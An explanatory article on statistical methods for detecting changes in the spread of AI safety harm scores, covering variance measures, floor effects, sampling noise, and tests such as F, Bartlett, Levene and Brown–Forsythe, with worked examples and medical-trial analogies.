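# Detecting changes in the spread of AI safety scores, not only in their mean

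## What spread means for a safety score

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often, or how badly, the model gives harmful answers to a set of test requests. Developers and researchers usually report the result as one average. Two models with the same average can behave very differently. One may fail occasionally on every request, while the other fails every time on a few requests and never on the rest. The spread of the scores, meaning how widely they vary around their centre, captures part of this difference.

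The same issue arises for a single model before and after a change in its training. A change that halves the average harm score may have improved the model's behaviour everywhere, or it may have removed the mild failures and left the severe ones.

### How an evaluation produces a score

An evaluator sends the model a prompt, such as a request for help with a fraudulent email, and the model writes an answer. Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. A judge, usually another model but sometimes a person, scores each answer, and the evaluator averages the scores. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that all these steps help define what the final number measures. An evaluator who changes the prompts, the settings, the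 judge or the averaging method may be estimating a different quantity under the same name.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure with 440 unsafe requests in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. An automatic judge decided whether each answer substantially helped with the request. The score was a harm rate, the share of requests that the model fulfilled, so a higher score means a more harmful model. Developers often report the share of harmless responses instead. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a safety document released with Claude Opus 4.1, reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for the model, which corresponds to a harm rate of 1.24%.

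Other judges give grades, such as the one Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. It had five possible scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), and they counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. Such a threshold discards information about spread. For example, if all of a model's answers moved from 0 to 0.5, its harm rate would stay at zero.

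### Measures of centre and spread

Suppose that such a judge gives five answers the scores 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, where 1 is the most harmful.

- The mean is the sum divided by the number of scores, here 0.3.
- The median is the middle score in order of size, here 0.25.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.135. (Analysts who treat the scores as a sample from a larger set divide by four instead of five, which gives 0.169.)
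- The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.37, and it has the same units as the scores.
- A quantile is the value that a given share of the scores does not exceed. The 0.75 quantile is 0.25 here, and the 0.25 quantile is 0.
- The interquartile range is the distance between those two quantiles, here 0.25.

The choice among these measures matters when a few scores are extreme. If the worst answer had scored 0.5 instead of 1, the variance would drop from 0.135 to 0.035, while the interquartile range would stay at 0.25. For yes-or-no scores, the variance gives no information beyond the mean, because a harm rate of p always has a variance of p(1 − p).

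Two sets of graded scores can easily have the same mean but different spreads. In *Moving Beyond the Mean*, Santos, Oivo and Juristo (2018) simulated two software development methods whose quality scores both averaged 0.4, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.2. They note that a risk-averse manager has reason to prefer the first method because its results are predictable, while an individual developer might gamble on the second. The same reasoning applies to any score where a bad result does more harm than a good result does good.

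Spread also differs from the margin of error often reported with an average. Anthropic gives the 98.76% figure with a margin of ±0.29%, but if each answer counts only as harmful or harmless, the standard deviation over single answers at that rate is about 11 percentage points. Collecting more answers shrinks the margin, which measures uncertainty about the average, but not the standard deviation, which measures variation in the model's behaviour.

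### Units of variation

"The variance of the harm rate" has no meaning until someone specifies what the scores vary over. An evaluator can put one prompt to a model 20 times and compute the variance over answers, or average the answers to each prompt and compute the variance between those averages. A developer can train the same model five times, changing only the training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), and compute the variance over seeds. An evaluator can also hold the answers fixed and vary the judge, or compare a collection of models. These are five different quantities, and one can change without another changing.

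*Brittlebench*, a 2026 study of how sensitive models are to wording, separates the variance due to its test items, the variance due to their phrasing, and the variation between runs.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also distinguishes sources of variation that average out from choices that do not. More items, phrasings and runs reduce the random part of the error, but they do not correct for a lenient judge. The temperature, model and scoring method are fixed choices, and their influence shrinks only if the evaluator repeats the work with different ones.

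What the judge scores can also affect how much of the spread comes from prompts and how much from repeated sampling. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts account for 36% of the variance in output quality and repeated sampling for 11%. For output quantity, the shares are 4% and 34%. Creative tasks differ from safety tests, so the percentages themselves may not apply to safety scores.

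### Two models with the same harm rate

Suppose two models take a test of 100 prompts. Model A gives a harmful answer 10% of the time on every prompt. Model B always gives a harmful answer on ten prompts and never on the other ninety.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Variance over single answers, all prompts together | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Variance between prompts | 0 | 0.09 |
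| Average variance within a prompt | 0.09 | 0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 independent tries at one prompt | 0.88 on every prompt | 1 on ten prompts, 0 on ninety |

The variance over single answers is the sum of the between-prompt and within-prompt parts. All of it lies within prompts for A and between prompts for B. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, give the general relation for an evaluator who averages K answers to each prompt. If pᵢ is the probability of a harmful answer on prompt i, then

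variance of the prompt averages = variance of pᵢ + (1/K) × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

With one answer per prompt, the formula gives a variance of 0.09 for both models, so an evaluator needs repeated answers to tell which kind of model they are testing. The variance falls to 0.011 for A with eight answers per prompt, but stays at 0.09 for B.

Real evaluations contain milder versions of this contrast. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used a statistical model to separate the two parts of the variance. NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more from question to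 question, as Model B does. The pattern was the opposite on questions about logical validity. These scores measured correctness, not safety, but the arithmetic is the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a closer counterpart in harm scores. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts from Llama 2 chat models, under each of 49 sampling settings. The harm rate for a single answer stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to produce a harmful answer, while others went from a probability of almost zero to a slightly larger one. Small probabilities matter over many tries because the chance of at least one failure in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of failure on a single try. For p = 0.01 and K = 49, that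 is already 0.39. The models had moved some way from the pattern of Model B towards that of Model A, with little change in the single-answer average.

### Worst cases, repeatability and the single checkpoint

An evaluator who fears a persistent attacker will worry more about Model A, since at least one of 20 tries at almost any prompt will probably succeed. Model B is safe on 90 prompts no matter how often the attacker asks, but an ordinary user who sends one of the other 10 gets a harmful answer on the first try. Neither pattern is safer in general. B's failures are easier to find, and perhaps to fix, if the test includes the prompts that trigger them.

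Developers already report some worst-case figures alongside averages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a single safe completion rate for most categories and notes that evaluations are subject to some variation. For multi-turn attacks, it also reports a stricter score, under which the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. These attackers adapt to the model's answers, so the formula for independent attempts does not apply directly.

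Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful prompts to five models to measure how far an average over single answers can mislead about worst cases. With one answer per prompt and random word choice switched off, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the prompts. After 10,000 random answers per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer was 74.0% for the Llama model and 63.9% for the Qwen model. Part of that rise may come from the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged an average of one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of prompts as failures even if every answer were harmless. An error rate that high is unlikely on every model, because the same judge found failures on only 17.9% of prompts for a third model, Olmo-3-7B. But judges can err more on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have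 a true harm rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected scores are 0.60 and 0.46.

Repeatability depends on a different variance, the variance of the overall harm rate across repeated runs of the test. If the prompts stay fixed and each is answered once per run, Model A's harm rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, while Model B's rate is exactly 10% every time. NIST distinguishes performance on a particular benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the evaluator drew 100 new prompts for each run, from a population in which Model B always answers one prompt in ten harmfully, B's harm rate would also have a standard deviation of 3 points. Asking each prompt eight times per run would cut A's standard deviation to about 1 point but leave B's at 3.

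Variation between runs can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Latif and colleagues tested a model and three retrained versions of it on 200 prompts, with one answer per prompt, and then repeated the test on the same saved models. One retrained version had a harm rate 3.0 points above the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points below it in the second. The answers had changed between runs even with random word choice switched off, which the researchers attribute to small rounding differences in the computation. The judge was probably not responsible for the reversal, because when it graded the second run's answers five times, its verdicts were unanimous in 98.67% of cases. With eight answers per prompt, the gap between the two models was 0.2 points, and its confidence interval included zero.

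None of this shows whether one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at some point in its training) is representative of others that the same method would produce. Fraser and colleagues measure repeatability by testing one checkpoint repeatedly, and separately measure reproducibility by training several with different seeds. Latif and colleagues state that their intervals cover fixed checkpoints and not independently trained runs. A precise harm rate for one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about a training method, since a single training run gives no estimate of the variance over seeds.

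### Location shifts

The simplest way for two sets of scores to differ is a location shift, in which one distribution is the other moved by a constant c. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, then F_new(x) = F_old(x − c) for every x. The mean, the median and every other quantile move by c, while the variance, standard deviation and interquartile range do not change.

Suppose a model's harm probabilities on three prompts are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and further training lowers them to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the standard deviation stays at 0.16, so this is a location shift. If the training had instead produced 0, 0.5 and 0.7, the mean would again be 0.4, but the standard deviation would be 0.29, and all of the improvement would have come from the prompt that was already the safest. Readers could not distinguish these two outcomes from the means alone.

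If two sets of safety scores differ in spread, the difference between them cannot be a pure location shift, in which the whole distribution moves without changing shape. Equal spread is not enough to establish a pure shift, because distributions with the same variance can have different shapes. The question is whether safety interventions and differences between models change the spread of scores or only their centre, and over which unit any change in spread occurs. No study appears to have focused on formally testing safety scores for equal variance, so most of the available evidence comes from work that reports spread without testing whether it differs.

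## What theory says a change in variance can show

A fall in variance after safety training may follow partly from the fall in the mean, because safety scores have a lowest possible value and safer models score closer to it. It may also come partly from the number of answers the evaluator collected for each prompt. Even a real change in spread does not show which prompts improved and which got worse.

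### Yes-or-no scores

The variance of yes-or-no scores, p(1 − p), follows from a short calculation. If harmful answers score 1, harmless ones score 0 and a share p is harmful, the mean is p. The harmful answers lie 1 − p above the mean and the harmless ones lie p below it, so the average squared distance from the mean is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

When training lowers the harm rate from 40% to 10%, the variance over single answers falls from 0.24 to 0.09, and the standard deviation falls from 0.49 to 0.30. The change in the harm rate fully accounts for this change in spread. A variance test on these scores would therefore only compare the two harm rates, and would do so poorly, because rates of 10% and 90% both have a variance of 0.09.

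A fall in the harm rate can raise or lower the variance, depending on where the rate starts. The variance peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are harmful, so a fall in the harm rate from 90% to 60% raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.24. Below 50%, every further reduction lowers it.

### Graded scores and the floor

Graded scores allow the spread to change while the mean stays the same, but only within limits. If the scores run from a to b and have mean m, then

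variance ≤ (m − a)(b − m).

To see why, take any score x on a scale from a to b, and let m be the mean score. The product (x − a)(b − x) is never negative, and its average over all scores equals (m − a)(b − m) minus the variance. The variance therefore cannot exceed (m − a)(b − m), and it reaches that value only if every score is either a or b. *Sidelining the mean* (Mestdagh, 2017) proves the limit another way. If two scores lie strictly inside the scale, moving the higher one up and the lower one down by the same amount keeps the mean and raises the variance. Repeating this leaves at most one score inside. Yes-or-no scores are always at the ends, so they have the largest variance that their mean allows.

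On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance can be at most 2 × 2 = 4 when the mean is 3, but only 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 when the mean is 1.5. It reaches 1.75 only if seven in eight answers score 1 and the rest score 5. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025) point out in *Under my umbrella* that whole-number scales also impose a lower limit on the variance. If a judge gives only whole grades, a mean of 1.5 requires a variance of at least 0.25, which occurs when half the answers score 1 and half score 2.

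These limits also affect comparisons of means. Fünderich and colleagues calculated the probability that a t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, would detect a half-point difference on a seven-point scale with 192 participants in total. The probability was about 80% or more at the very end of the scale, but it could be below 25% in the middle, where scores can be much more spread out.

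A floor effect can reduce the variance well below the limit. Suppose that equal shares of a model's answers receive each grade from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, and that retraining makes every answer two grades less harmful. The judge cannot give a grade below 1, so 60% of the answers now score 1, 20% score 2 and 20% score 3. The mean falls from 3 to 1.6 and the variance falls from 2 to 0.64. The retraining had the same effect on every answer, but the grades of answers that started at 1 or 2 could not fall by the full two points. The same thing happens at the top of a scale. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* describes a simulation that recoded every test score above 33 as 33. The median was less distorted than the mean, and the variance was badly biased, partly because its formula uses the distorted mean.

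Psychologists meet this problem when they ask people to rate their emotions several times a day. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* (Anvari, Rensing and colleagues, 2023) explains that, on a scale from 1 to 7, a person whose negative emotions average 2 has less room to vary than someone who averages 4. Earlier studies had linked variable emotions to lower well-being, but the paper reports that the correlation becomes much smaller once researchers adjust the standard deviation for the mean, so the average may account for much of the apparent effect of spread.

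*Sidelining the Mean* (Mestdagh, Pe and colleagues, 2018) proposes a correction called the relative variability index, which divides the observed spread by the largest spread possible at the observed mean. On the 1–5 scale, a standard deviation of 1 gives an index of 0.5 at a mean of 3 and 0.76 at a mean of 1.5. For yes-or-no scores, the index is always 1 (unless all the scores are identical), which correctly shows that their spread adds no information beyond the mean.

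The correction magnifies small differences near the ends of the scale. Mestdagh and colleagues compare a person who alternates between 0 and 1 on a 0–100 scale with one who alternates between 50 and 51. Their standard deviations are equal, but the index is about 0.07 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The researchers think this is justified because the step from 0 to 1 seems larger to most people, but they warn that the index magnifies measurement errors in the same proportion. They suggest giving less weight to cases near the bounds, and they leave out cases whose mean lies exactly on a bound because the index would divide by zero. These limitations are a problem for safety scores, because the models and prompts of most interest often have averages near the bottom of the scale.

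The index corrects for the limit on the variance but not for scores that pile up at the floor. In the retraining example, it falls from 0.71 to 0.56 even though every answer improved by the same amount. Mestdagh and colleagues found a similar under-correction in simulations where an S-shaped curve squeezed normally distributed values into the range from 0 to 1.

### Sampling noise in prompt rates

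The formula for prompt averages in Latif and colleagues uses the same result. A prompt's observed harm rate over n independent answers varies around its true harm probability p with variance p(1 − p)/n. The average of this variance across prompts adds to the variance from real differences between them.

Suppose the true rates average 0.2 and have a variance of 0.01. The average of p(1 − p) is then 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15. With five answers per prompt, the observed rates have a variance of 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. With 20 answers per prompt, it is 0.01 + 0.0075 = 0.0175. An evaluator who collected five answers per prompt from an old model and 20 from a new one would see the variance fall by more than half, even if the two models were identical.

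Unequal numbers of scores per prompt within one test cause a similar problem. If the judge returns no verdict on some answers, a few prompts may have only two usable scores, so their observed rates can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Those prompts can look extreme even when their true rates are not.

Using the same n throughout removes this source of error, but the noise still depends on the harm rate. Suppose every prompt has the same harm probability and the evaluator collects ten answers to each. If training lowers that probability from 0.4 to 0.1 for every prompt, the variance of the observed rates falls from 0.024 to 0.009, even though the prompts had no real differences before or after training.

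One remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. If q is the observed rate on a prompt from n answers, the average of q(1 − q)/(n − 1) over prompts is an unbiased estimate of the noise term. This requires at least two answers per prompt. When the true variance is small, the result of the subtraction can be negative, and analysts usually replace it with zero.

Overdispersion models separate the two parts in a single step. Overdispersion means that counts vary more than independent draws at one fixed probability would. The most common model for harm counts of this kind is the beta-binomial. It assumes that each prompt's harm probability comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that the answers to a prompt are independent once that probability is fixed. Mestdagh gives the variance of a beta distribution with mean μ as μ(1 − μ)/(1 + v), where a larger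 v means that the values lie closer together. If ρ stands for 1/(1 + v), the variance of the observed rates is

(μ(1 − μ)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

When ρ is 0, all prompts have the same harm probability and the observed variance is only sampling noise. When ρ is 1, each prompt gets a harmful answer either always or never. Model A and Model B from the previous section are these two extremes. In the example with five and 20 answers, the observed variances of 0.04 and 0.0175 are 1.25 and 2.19 times the noise that a single shared probability would produce. Both multiples give a ρ of 0.0625, so the apparent difference between the models disappears.

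When analysts fit the model to the counts, the fit uses each prompt's own n, so unequal values need no separate correction. The parameter ρ is also the square of the relative variability index, computed from the true rates instead of the observed ones. Analysts can therefore compare ρ between two AI models to test whether the spread changed by more than the change in the mean would imply. This test is less reliable if the beta distribution fits badly. For example, no beta distribution can describe a model whose harm probability is almost zero on most prompts and about one half on a small cluster.

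### Changes on individual prompts

If an evaluator puts the same prompts to a model before and after retraining, each prompt has a change D, its new score minus its old one. Since the new score is the old score plus D,

Var(after) − Var(before) = Var(D) + 2 Cov(before, D).

Var(D) measures how unequal the changes are. The covariance is positive if high-scoring prompts tend to have larger values of D and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. For harm scores, a negative covariance usually means the worst prompts improved most.

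If every prompt changes by the same amount, both terms on the right are zero and the variance stays the same. *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests* uses this fact to explain why researchers test for equal variances when they want to know whether a treatment has the same effect on everyone. Unequal variances rule out a constant shift, but equal variances don't prove there was one, because the covariance term can cancel Var(D) even when Var(D) is large.

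The following harm rates, in percent, show how this can happen.

| Prompt | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | −15 |

The new rates, in increasing order, are 5, 15, 25 and 35. The whole distribution, including every quantile, has moved down by exactly 5 points, so the variance is still 125 and no comparison of the two distributions could distinguish this retraining from one that lowered each prompt's rate by 5 points. Yet prompts 1 and 3 became more dangerous. In the identity, Var(D) is 100 and the covariance is −50, so Var(D) and twice the covariance cancel.

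The evaluator can find the problem only by pairing each old score with its new score and looking at the changes. A variance test for paired scores does not help here, because it still compares two variances that are equal.

Sampling noise also complicates this. With 20 answers per prompt before and after, noise alone would give the observed changes in the table a standard deviation of about 13 points, more than the 10 points of real variation among them. With 200 answers, it would contribute about 4 points. Noise also creates a spurious negative covariance between a prompt's first score and its change, because a prompt that scored high by chance in the first test will tend to score lower in the second, even if the model hasn't changed. A researcher who sees that the worst prompts improved most should therefore check whether their scores would also rise if the first test were repeated on the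 unchanged model.

### Raw, relative and logarithmic scales

Suppose instead that retraining halves the harm rate on every prompt, so that 10, 20, 30 and 40 become 5, 10, 15 and 20. The standard deviation falls from 11.2 to 5.6 points, so the change is not a location shift. It becomes one on a log scale, because log(x/2) = log x − log 2. Every value then falls by the same amount, about 0.69 in natural logarithms, and the spread does not change.

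Subtracting 5 points from every prompt's rate has the opposite effect. It is a location shift in percentage points, but it widens the spread of the logarithms, because it halves a rate of 10% but reduces a rate of 40% by only one eighth. Neither halving nor subtracting is a location shift on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)). Halving a rate of 10% reduces the odds of a harmful answer to 47% of their old value, while halving a rate of 40% reduces them to 38%.

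Whether training changed the spread therefore depends on the scale, and the data cannot determine which scale is right. Percentage points are better for estimating how many harmful answers users will receive, and logarithms are better for checking whether training reduced the harm rate by the same proportion on every kind of request. However, zero has no logarithm, and many prompts have an observed harm rate of zero. Analysts can add a small constant first, but the result may then depend on the constant.

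Another option is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It stays at 0.45 when all four harm rates halve. *Understanding variability*, which discusses how to combine variances from several studies, recommends comparing coefficients of variation when the standard deviation tends to grow with the mean, as it does in many biological measurements. Geneticists disagree about whether to transform the data instead. *The Statistical Scale Effect as a Source of Positive Genetic Correlation* mentions advice to avoid such transformations while their value is disputed.

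Measuring spread relative to the mean can change the conclusion. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects Using Analysis and Meta-analysis of Differences* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 trials of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The variance of cholesterol levels among treated patients was 0.66 times that in the control groups. Relative to the mean, though, treated patients varied slightly more, with a coefficient of variation 0.02 to 0.03 higher. The evidence for this increase was weak.

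Mills and colleagues recommend the coefficient of variation only for scales with a true zero, which a 1–5 harm grade lacks. Scores with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 have a coefficient of 0.67, but relabelling the same grades 0 to 4 would raise it to 2. Harm rates do have a true zero, but they also have an upper limit, and for yes-or-no scores the coefficient again depends only on the harm rate. When the harm rate falls from 40% to 10%, the coefficient rises from 1.22 to 3 while the standard deviation falls by 39%. Researchers using different measures could therefore report that training reduced the spread or that it more than doubled it, when both results only reflect the fall in the harm rate.

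### The dispute over variance ratios in medicine

Medical researchers have reason to infer individual effects from variances because each patient in an ordinary drug trial receives either the drug or a placebo, so nobody can observe D for that patient. If the drug helps some people much more than others, a difference in variance between the two groups may be the only sign of it in the published results.

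*Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* examined 208 trials for that sign and found a statistically significant difference in variance in 40 of them (19%). On average, the variance in the treated group was 0.89 times that in the control group. The 40 trials are evidence against a constant effect on the scale each trial used. The other 168 are compatible with a constant effect but do not establish one. Three of the paper's six peer reviewers did not approve the version that Mills and colleagues cite.

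Antidepressants have produced the sharpest disagreement. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, analysed 169 trials with 58,687 patients. The drugs improved scores on a common depression scale by only about two points more than placebo, which is probably too little for a doctor to notice. Some psychiatrists defend the drugs by arguing that a small average benefit may hide large benefits for some patients. Volkmann and colleagues estimated the ratio of the standard deviations under drug and placebo at 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.02.

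Other groups had used the same data and reached opposite conclusions. Those who compared standard deviations found no sign of varying effects, while one group that compared coefficients of variation concluded that effects did vary. Volkmann and colleagues attribute the conflict to the assumption behind each measure. Researchers who use the ratio of standard deviations assume that the spread does not depend on the mean, while those who use the ratio of coefficients assume that the spread rises in proportion to the mean. In these data a 10% higher mean went with a standard deviation only about 1% higher, which is much closer to the first assumption. The average improvement was about 22% larger with the drugs than with placebo, so even identical standard deviations would have given a ratio of coefficients of 1/1.22, or 0.82, which is the value the researchers found.

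They then asked how much individual effects could vary if the ratio were 1.02, the top of their interval. Their formula is the identity for paired changes in another form, with the response to placebo as the "before" score. The answer depends on the correlation between a patient's response to placebo and the additional effect of the drug:

- With no correlation, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be at most 1.5 points.
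- With a correlation of −0.4, it could be as high as 6.5 points.
- With a correlation of −1, it could be as high as 15.5 points, and more than a third of patients could gain over seven points from the drug.

The trials cannot reveal this correlation, but Volkmann and colleagues consider a nearly constant effect more likely. A constant effect always produces a ratio close to 1, whereas widely varying effects do so only if patients who respond least to placebo benefit more from the drug, by about the amount needed to keep the variances equal. By this reasoning, a ratio close to 1 should raise confidence in a constant effect but cannot prove it.

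This argument seems reasonable for antidepressants but weaker for harm scores, where we should expect a negative correlation. A prompt with a harm rate of 2% can improve by at most 2 points, while one at 60% can improve by up to 60. Equal variances would still require a particular balance between the two terms of the identity, but one of the conditions that Volkmann and colleagues find implausible is normal for safety training.

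Mills and colleagues raise objections to the opposite inference, that unequal variances show that effects differ between types of patient. The variance may instead differ because it depends on the mean, because scores have reached the floor of the scale, because some patients did not follow the treatment, or because the treatment changed how much each patient varies from day to day. In a trial of online therapy for depression with 210 patients at follow-up, the variance of depression scores in the therapy group was 0.69 times that in the control group, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.0. Adjusting for how depressed patients were at the start reduced the estimated difference in variance from 56 to 21. Severely depressed patients had apparently gained more from the therapy, although the floor of the scale may also have contributed to the difference in variance.

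The width of that interval is typical. Mills and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a single trial has little power to detect unequal variances unless it is very large, and they recommend combining trials. Safety evaluators can avoid part of the problem by giving both models the same prompts and examining the changes directly. They cannot pair repeated answers this way, because the seventh answer from the old model has no counterpart among the new model's answers. Training runs that start from different seeds often cannot be paired either. In those cases an evaluator can compare only the two distributions, as in a drug trial.

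## How the variance tests work

When scores cannot be paired, an evaluator has to decide whether two groups differ in spread by more than chance would produce. A variance test starts from the null hypothesis that the populations behind the groups have equal spread. It reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, and gives a p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A small sample can easily miss a real difference, so a large p-value is not evidence of equal spread.

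Suppose a developer trains a model five times with each of three methods, using different seeds, and measures each run's harm rate as a percentage.

| Method | Harm rates | Mean | Median | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| Q | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 3.16 |
| R | 2, 3, 4, 5, 16 | 6 | 4 | 32.5 | 5.70 |

Each variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean divided by four rather than five, because the five runs are a sample of the runs each method could produce. For P, that sum is 10, so the variance is 2.5. Q has twice P's standard deviation. R is identical to P except for one bad run.

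The tests for unpaired scores assume that all the scores are independent. For a question about seeds, each training run therefore contributes one score. A developer with five runs per method has five scores per method, even if each run answers 1,000 prompts. The example also assumes that each harm rate comes from enough answers to make sampling noise negligible.

### The F test and Bartlett's test

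The F test compares two groups. Its null hypothesis is that the scores come from two normal distributions with the same variance, and its statistic is the ratio of the sample variances,

F = s₂²/s₁².

If the null hypothesis is true, this ratio follows an F distribution. The shape of the distribution depends on each group's degrees of freedom, which are one less than its number of scores.

For P and Q, the variance ratio is 10/2.5 = 4. With four degrees of freedom in each group, a ratio of 4 or more has a probability of 0.104. Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives p = 0.21. For P and R, the ratio is 32.5/2.5 = 13 and p = 0.03. The test does not detect that Q has twice the standard deviation of P, but it finds a significant difference for R that is due entirely to one run. If that run had scored 6 instead of 16, R would be the same as P. With only five runs per method,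 the variance ratio must reach 9.6 for significance, which means one standard deviation must be about 3.1 times the other.

Bartlett's test extends the comparison to any number of groups, again assuming normal distributions. For k groups with N scores in total, of which nᵢ are in group i, NIST's *Bartlett's Test* gives the statistic as

T = [(N − k) ln s_p² − Σ(nᵢ − 1) ln sᵢ²] / C.

Here s_p² is the average of the group variances weighted by nᵢ − 1, and C is a correction for small samples:

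C = 1 + [Σ 1/(nᵢ − 1) − 1/(N − k)] / [3(k − 1)].

The numerator is zero when all the variances are equal and grows as they differ more. Analysts compare T to a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

For P and R, the pooled variance is (4 × 2.5 + 4 × 32.5)/8 = 17.5. The numerator is 8 ln 17.5 − 4 ln 2.5 − 4 ln 32.5 = 5.31, C is 1.125, and T is 4.72, so p is 0.03. For P and Q, T is 1.59 and p is 0.21. A single test of all three methods gives T = 5.13 and p = 0.08. Adding Q, whose variance lies between the other two, makes the result non-significant.

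Both tests depend heavily on the scores being normally distributed, because the uncertainty of a sample variance depends on the kurtosis of the scores. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised deviations, which is 3 for a normal distribution and larger when outliers are common. *Comparing Variances and Other Measures of Dispersion* (Boos and Brownie, 2004) explains that in large samples the logarithm of s² has a variance of about (kurtosis − 1)/n. The F test in effect always uses 2/n, the value for a normal distribution. At a kurtosis of 5 the true value is twice as large, and a one-sided F test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 12.2%. For Bartlett's test on five groups, the actual rate is 31.5%. These are large-sample results, so collecting more scores does not solve the problem. Tests of means are much less sensitive to non-normality, because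 averages of many scores are close to normally distributed even when the scores are not.

One correction is to estimate the kurtosis from the data and multiply Bartlett's statistic by 2/(kurtosis − 1). The estimate is N times the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations from the group means, divided by the square of the sum of the squared deviations. For P and R this is 10 × 10,388/140² = 5.3, which reduces T from 4.72 to 2.19 and raises p from 0.03 to 0.14. For P and Q the estimate is 2.3, and p falls from 0.21 to 0.12. An estimate of kurtosis from ten scores is very imprecise, and one outlier can dominate the estimate just as it dominates the variance.

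### Levene's test and the Brown–Forsythe test

In 1960, Howard Levene proposed a test of spread that is less sensitive to kurtosis. He replaced each score with its distance from its group's mean, then compared the average distances using analysis of variance, the standard test for a difference between several means. This turned a question about spread into one about means, for which robust methods already existed. Gastwirth, Gel and Miao (2009) note in *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances on Statistical Theory and Practice* that Levene wanted to check the assumption of equal variances before comparing means. Modern tests of means no longer need this check, but Gastwirth and his colleagues still consider Levene's test valuable when researchers want to study the spread itself.

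The Brown–Forsythe test makes one change to Levene's test and measures distances from the median. In either version, let zᵢⱼ be the distance of score j in group i from the group's centre, z̄ᵢ the average distance in that group, and z̄ the average over all groups. The statistic is

F = [(N − k)/(k − 1)] × Σ nᵢ(z̄ᵢ − z̄)² / ΣΣ(zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢ)².

Analysts compare the test statistic with an F distribution with k − 1 and N − k degrees of freedom. The distances from the median in the example are as follows.

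| Method | Distances from the median | Average distance | Sum of squares around that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Q | 4, 2, 0, 2, 4 | 2.4 | 11.2 |
| R | 2, 1, 0, 1, 12 | 3.2 | 98.8 |

For P and Q, the overall average distance is 1.8, and each group's average differs from it by 0.6. The statistic is 8 × (5 × 0.6² + 5 × 0.6²)/(2.8 + 11.2) = 28.8/14 = 2.06, and p is 0.19. Like the F test, the Brown–Forsythe test does not detect that Q's standard deviation is twice P's. If Q's scores stayed evenly spaced, its standard deviation would have to be about 3.9 times P's for the result to be significant.

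For P and R, the overall average is 2.2 and each group's average differs from it by 1. The statistic is 8 × (5 × 1² + 5 × 1²)/(2.8 + 98.8) = 80/101.6 = 0.79, and p is 0.40. The bad run raises R's average distance, but it raises the variation of the distances within R even more, and that variation is in the denominator.

No single bad run, however extreme, could have made the test significant here. If R's last score lies d points above the median, where d is at least 2, the statistic equals (d − 2)²/(d² − 2d + 7), which is always less than 1, and significance requires 5.32. This insensitivity is reasonable if the question is whether the two methods generally differ in spread, because one run in five is weak evidence of that. But p = 0.40 should not reassure a developer who fears an occasional disastrous run.

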